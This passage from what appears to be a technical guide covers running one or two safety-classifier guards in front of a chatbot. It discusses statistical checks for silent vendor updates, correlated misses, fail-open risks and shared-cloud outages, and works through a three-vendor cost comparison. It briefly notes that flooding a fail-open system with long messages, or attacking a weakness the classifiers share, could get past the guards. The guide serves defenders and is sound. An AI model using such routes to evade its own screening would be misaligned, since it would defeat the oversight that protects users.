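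If the guard hadn't changed and its verdicts only varied at random, they would switch in each direction about equally often. The statistic would then exceed 3.84 about once in 20 tests and 10.83 about once in 1,000. It would reach 26.7 less than once in a million tests, so chance does not explain this change.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the miss rates of 20% and 24% came from different sets of 1,000 items, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

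The right alarm level depends on how often the test runs. A level of 3.84 suits a single check after an announced update, but in weekly tests of an unchanged guard it would raise two or three false alarms a year. A level of 10.83 suits weekly tests because it would raise about one false alarm in 19 years. If fewer than about 25 verdicts changed, the exact version of the test, which uses coin-toss probabilities, is more reliable. In that version, eight items newly missed and none newly caught would have a probability of about 0.8% if the guard were unchanged.

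McNemar's test detects only net changes. If a guard newly misses 50 items and newly catches 50 others, the statistic is zero, although 100 verdicts have changed and the vendor has almost certainly replaced the model. The deployer therefore also needs an alert for the total number of changed verdicts. If the two runs on the first day gave identical results, even five changes a week later are reason to ask the vendor what changed. The harmless items need the same two checks, because an update can also increase false alarms.

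### Recalculating the overlap

After any real change, including an improvement, the deployer should recount the items both guards miss. Suppose guards A and B start with independent misses, and after an update from its vendor, A catches 80 of the 1,000 harmful items that it used to miss and misses 30 that it used to catch.

| Harmful items, of 1,000 | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
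| A misses | 200 | 150 |
| B misses | 300 | 300 |
| Both miss | 60 | 75 |
| A misses and B catches | 140 | 75 |

A has clearly improved, with a McNemar's statistic of 22.7. But B already caught 70 of the 80 items that A newly catches, and B misses 25 of the 30 that A newly misses. So the share of items that both miss rises from 6% to 7.5%, and the correlation between their misses rises from zero to about 0.18. A's vendor might have caused this by training the update on the same public dataset that B's vendor used.

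The evidence that the pair has become worse is weaker than the evidence that A has improved. The pair now misses 25 items it used to catch and catches 10 it used to miss, which gives a statistic of 6.4. Chance alone would produce a change that large 1% to 2% of the time. If the vendor still offers the old version, the deployer could run a few hundred more harmful items through both versions before deciding whether to keep the old one.

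### When a guard doesn't respond

If a guard returns an error or takes too long, the deployer's software can block the message (fail closed) or let it through unscreened (fail open). Someone has to choose deliberately, because programmers can make software fail open by accident. For example, when OpenAI supplies moderation results alongside a model's answer, a failed check can return an error in place of the scores. Software that only checks for a positive flag would then pass the message. OpenAI's sample code checks for the error first.

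If the guard doesn't respond, Cloudflare automatically blocks the request for any customer who has set at least one harm category to "block".

Streaming can expose users to unscreened text even when every service is working. Many chatbots display an answer word by word, but OpenAI's scores for a streamed answer arrive only after the model has finished it. A deployer who wants to use these scores to block harmful answers has to hold back the whole answer until the scores arrive.

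Time limits can leave messages unscreened even without an outage. Suppose the software waits two seconds for a verdict and 0.5% of checks take longer. A chatbot with 100,000 messages a day would then block or pass 500 of them unscreened every day. Usage limits have the same effect. A guard limited to 10,000 tokens a minute can screen only 100 messages of 100 tokens in that time. If an attacker discovers that the system fails open, flooding it with long messages could be an easy way to bypass the guard.

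If one of two guards goes down, the deployer can also rely on the other. In the example where the guards miss 20% and 30% and have a miss correlation of 0.5, both together miss 15.2%. Losing one for an hour raises that to 20% or 30%, which does limited damage, and lowering the remaining guard's threshold would reduce the damage further. Running on one guard may be acceptable for a shop's assistant, but an assistant that can move money should probably stop until both are back.

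Always failing closed makes the chatbot less available. A guard that is up 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. If the chatbot stops whenever either of two such guards is down, it could be unavailable for up to 17.5 hours a year.

### When both guards fail together

If the two services each have a published uptime of 99.9%, each is down for about 526 minutes a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for 0.1% of 0.1% of the year, or about half a minute. But if a fifth of each one's downtime comes from failures of a cloud that they share, they are down together for at least 105 minutes, about 200 times as long, even though their published uptime is the same.

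On 12 June 2025, an outage at Google Cloud stopped several Cloudflare services for almost two and a half hours, because they relied on data that Cloudflare partly stored with Google. One was Workers AI, which runs the guard in Cloudflare's Guardrails. A deployer who had paired Guardrails with a guard hosted on Google Cloud could have lost both at once, even though Cloudflare and Google are separate companies with their own networks. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one of Amazon's cloud regions, in Virginia, disrupted many other companies' services for about 15 hours, which is more downtime than a 99.9% service should have in a year.

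Guards can also fail together by coincidence. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI's moderation model had higher error rates than usual for 90 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025). Groq shut down Llama Guard 3 the same day. A deployer who used both and had overlooked Groq's email could have had no working guard that evening.

Averaged over a year, outages let through far fewer harmful messages than ordinary misses do. If harmful messages arrive evenly, 105 minutes without guards lets through about 0.02% of them, compared with the 15.2% that the pair in the example misses while running. But attackers may notice an outage and exploit it, so harmful messages may be concentrated in those minutes. A shared cloud is less of a problem if the assistant runs on it too, because the assistant stops at the same time and produces no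 answers to screen.

Deployers can ask each vendor which cloud and region it uses, and which other providers it needs to respond. They can keep a small open guard on machines elsewhere as a reserve, and include it in the overlap tests. They should also rehearse an outage in a test copy of the system by disconnecting each guard in turn, then both, and checking each time whether the assistant answers a message that the guards normally block.

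## Deciding whether to add a second vendor

A second vendor's guard can be worth adding even if it misses many of the same messages as the first, but the money might buy more protection elsewhere. Official security guidance contains reasons for both choices, sometimes in the same document.

### The case for mixing vendors

As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, correlated misses shrink the gain from a second guard without necessarily removing it. In one of their tests, an attacker got past the strongest of six safeguards on 64.7% of attempts and past all six together on 57.3%. Separate tests of the six had predicted 47.3%, so more than half of the expected improvement disappeared. (With 300 attempts on each arrangement, even the remaining 7 points could partly be luck. The six were also different kinds of safeguard, not guards from six vendors.)

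*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards institute NIST, includes the option of requiring different suppliers for chosen safeguards. It gives the example of malware scanners, which vendors update at different times and with different priorities, so at least one is more likely to detect a new threat. This reason is weaker for open guards, which rarely change, but it could apply to a hosted guard whose vendor responds quickly to new attacks.

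NIST also argues that attackers who have to defeat several safeguards must work harder and are more likely to be detected. An attacker who needs one wording that gets past both guards will probably send more failed attempts, and each failure gives the deployer a chance to notice the account. The benefit is smaller if the guards share a weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed, citing work by Biggio and colleagues, write that an attacker who targets something all the classifiers share can defeat the whole set with the effort needed to defeat one.

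A second vendor also protects against losing the first. NIST's supply-chain guidance (copy on myctrl.tools) covers suppliers that go out of business or break their contracts, and recommends contracts that let the customer switch to a similar product from another manufacturer at a similar price. If one vendor withdraws its guard, a deployer running two still has the other, which matters when the notice is as short as Groq's 23 days. But a tested spare gives most of this protection without screening every message.

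### The case for one well-tested guard

Artificial Analysis calls a guard "a tax on every request" because it adds cost and delay to each message it screens. A second guard adds more cost, but it may add no further delay if both run at the same time. Guards that take 100 and 400 milliseconds add 500 milliseconds when run one after the other, but only 400 when run together. The system can hide some of the delay on prompts by letting the assistant start work while the guards check them. For answers, it may have to hold back text until both guards finish.

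Adding guards also increases false alarms. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety guide *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* notes that duplicating equipment usually makes a system more reliable but also more likely to act when it shouldn't. To limit this, plant designers often require several signals to agree before the system acts. Requiring a pair of guards to agree leads to more misses, as voting among antivirus engines does.

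Combined guards refuse fewer harmless prompts in total when their errors overlap. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards separately, 60% of harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them, compared with the 81% expected if the safeguards had refused prompts independently. A deployer who picks a second guard because its errors differ from the first's will therefore have more harmless prompts refused than if the errors overlapped.

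Two products are also harder to manage than one. CSF Tools' *SC-29*, a copy of another NIST control, recommends mixing technologies to protect against failures with a common cause, but warns that the added complexity can lead to mistakes. For example, a programmer used to Llama Guard could misread Granite Guardian's "yes" as "safe".

With a second hosted service, another company also receives every user message, including any personal details. The deployer then has another data contract to negotiate and another possible source of leaks. It can avoid this by running an open guard model on its own machines.

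The deployer might do better to spend the money on its first guard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed set one detector's threshold to block 1% of general instructions, it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. A deployer that has never set its threshold on its own traffic might gain more from a week of labelling that traffic than from a second product. Artificial Analysis advises deployers in high-stakes fields to give more weight to how many of their own field's harms a guard catches than to its average score.

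The IAEA recommends that designers justify their decision whether or not they use diverse equipment. It suggests using such equipment when they can't show that a function is reliable enough without it. By that standard, a second vendor makes most sense when the first guard still misses too much after careful tuning.

### Alternatives to a second vendor

The easiest alternative to adding a second vendor is to lower the first guard's threshold, which takes only minutes. Suppose an assistant receives 1 million messages a month, of which 10,000 are harmful. If a lower threshold raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%, the guard blocks another 9,900 harmless messages a month. If it also catches 200 more harmful ones, it blocks about 50 harmless messages for each extra catch. Lowering the threshold helps only with harmful messages that scored just below the old one.

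A deployer with an open guard can also train it on its recorded misses. It can find these by renting a second guard for a month, running both on a sample of traffic, and having people label the messages on which the guards disagree. If the second guard supplied the labels instead, the first would learn its errors. The deployer should check that the rental contract allows this use, and keep its test items out of the training data. This method can't find messages that both guards miss, so it works best alongside user complaints and random checks.

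If a harm falls outside the first guard's taxonomy, the deployer can write rules for it and enforce them with a policy-following guard or, in simple cases, ordinary software. Ghanem argues that, for the problems they cover, tools with fixed rules don't share the blind spots of trained models. A program that checks for valid card numbers will find them however the user words the request, but it can't recognise a veiled threat.

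The fourth option is to have people review messages that score close to the threshold. If 0.5% of the 1 million messages do, and each takes a minute to review, reviewers will spend about 83 hours a month on them. Ghanem warns that people who see a machine's verdict first may stop judging independently, and cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. So the review software should hide the guard's score until the reviewer has decided. It can also mix in messages with known answers to check that reviewers are paying attention. Reviewers will never see harmful messages that the guard scored very low, and users of a live chat may not wait for a decision.

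### An example: choosing among three guards

An online marketplace in Malaysia runs an assistant with the traffic described above: 1 million messages a month, 10,000 of them harmful. Customers write 80% of the harmful messages in English and 20% in Malay. The marketplace runs an open guard, A, which flags 2% of harmless messages in each language. It is considering adding a hosted guard, X, Y or Z, each from a different vendor. (All the numbers are invented.)

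When each candidate is also set to flag 2% of harmless messages, X misses 16% of harmful English messages, Z 20% and Y 24%. X would be the best choice based on these scores alone.

The marketplace tests each candidate together with A on 1,000 harmful English messages, 500 harmful Malay ones and several thousand harmless ones in each language. For each pair, it raises the guards' thresholds until the two together flag 2% of harmless messages in each language, so no pair blocks more harmless messages than A does now. The marketplace also tests a version of A that it has trained on harmful messages missed in other traffic.

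| Arrangement | Misses, English | Misses, Malay | Extra caught per 1,000 harmful | Monthly cost | Cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, as now | 18% | 40% | – | – | – |
| A after retraining | 14% | 25% | 62 | $1,240 | $2 |
| A with X | 14% | 34% | 44 | $2,200 | $5 |
| A with Y | 9% | 22% | 108 | $3,240 | $3 |
| A with Z | 12% | 39% | 50 | $1,000 | $2 |

The costs are in addition to what A costs now, and include fees, computing and staff time. Adding Y catches 90 more of every 1,000 harmful English messages and 180 more of every 1,000 harmful Malay ones. Since 80% of harmful messages are in English and 20% are in Malay, the average is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 180 = 108 more per 1,000, or 1,080 more a month if there are 10,000 harmful messages. Dividing $3,240 by 1,080 gives $3 per extra catch.

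X has the best score on its own, but adding it to A catches the fewest extra messages, at the highest cost per extra catch. This may be because X, according to its documentation, has the same base model as A and some of the same training data. Y is weaker alone, but it catches half of the English messages that A currently misses. Replacing A with X would only cut English misses from 18% to 16%.

Z costs little per extra catch but barely helps in Malay, where A is weakest. Retraining A costs the same per extra catch and helps much more in Malay, so the choice is between retraining A and adding Y. Adding Y costs $2,000 a month more than retraining and catches 460 more harmful messages, or about $4.35 each. The marketplace should add Y if stopping a typical harmful message is worth more than that and it can share customers' messages with another company. Otherwise, it should retrain A. Doing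 both might work better still, but retraining changes what A misses, so the marketplace would have to measure the pair again.

The winner of a comparison like this was probably a little lucky, so its result may look better than it should. The marketplace therefore tests A and Y on new messages, with the same settings, before claiming anything about them. This time, 96 of 1,000 harmful English messages and 117 of 500 harmful Malay ones get past both models, slightly more than before.

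### How to word the claim

The marketplace can now use the result in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It could write:

> Guard A, version 2.1, and Service Y, model y-2026-10, screen every customer message, and we block a message if either guard flags it. From 9 to 20 November 2026, we tested both guards with their live settings on messages from our own traffic that we had not used to choose or tune them. Two people labelled each message under our harm policy without seeing the guards' results. Both guards missed the same 96 of 1,000 harmful English messages (9.6%, 95% interval 7.9% to 11.6%) and the same 117 of 500 harmful Malay messages (23.4%, 95% interval 19.9% to 27.3%). At least one guard flagged 2.2% of 5,000 harmless messages. At the same false-alarm rate, Guard A alone missed 18.5% of the harmful English messages and 41% of the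 harmful Malay messages. Service Y's vendor has not disclosed its base model, training data or label sources. Our test did not include deliberate attacks or messages that mix English and Malay. These results stop applying if either guard, its settings or our harm policy changes, and on 31 May 2027 at the latest.

Readers can use the figures for Guard A alone to judge what the second vendor adds. The note about undisclosed lineage matters because Service Y could share a weakness with Guard A that the test didn't reveal, so the result may not hold for other kinds of message.

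If the marketplace also wants to make a claim about attacks, it needs to test the whole system against them. The claim should name the attack methods, the assistant's model and the number of tries per request.

The claim "Two independent vendors protect our assistant" would be much weaker. Ghanem describes an engineering standard that defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation, but points out that two organisations could meet all three conditions and still license the same model. The IAEA similarly notes that power plant equipment from different manufacturers may contain the same processor or operating system. It does not accept different manufacturers' names or model numbers as sufficient evidence of diversity unless designers have considered whether the equipment shares such components. It also expects designers to demonstrate that the diversity they chose protects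 against shared failures as claimed.

In the marketplace example, "two independent vendors" would describe both A with X and A with Y, although Y adds more than twice as many catches as X. The phrase also doesn't include a date or condition for retesting, so it could stay in the safety case after an update makes both guards miss the same messages.
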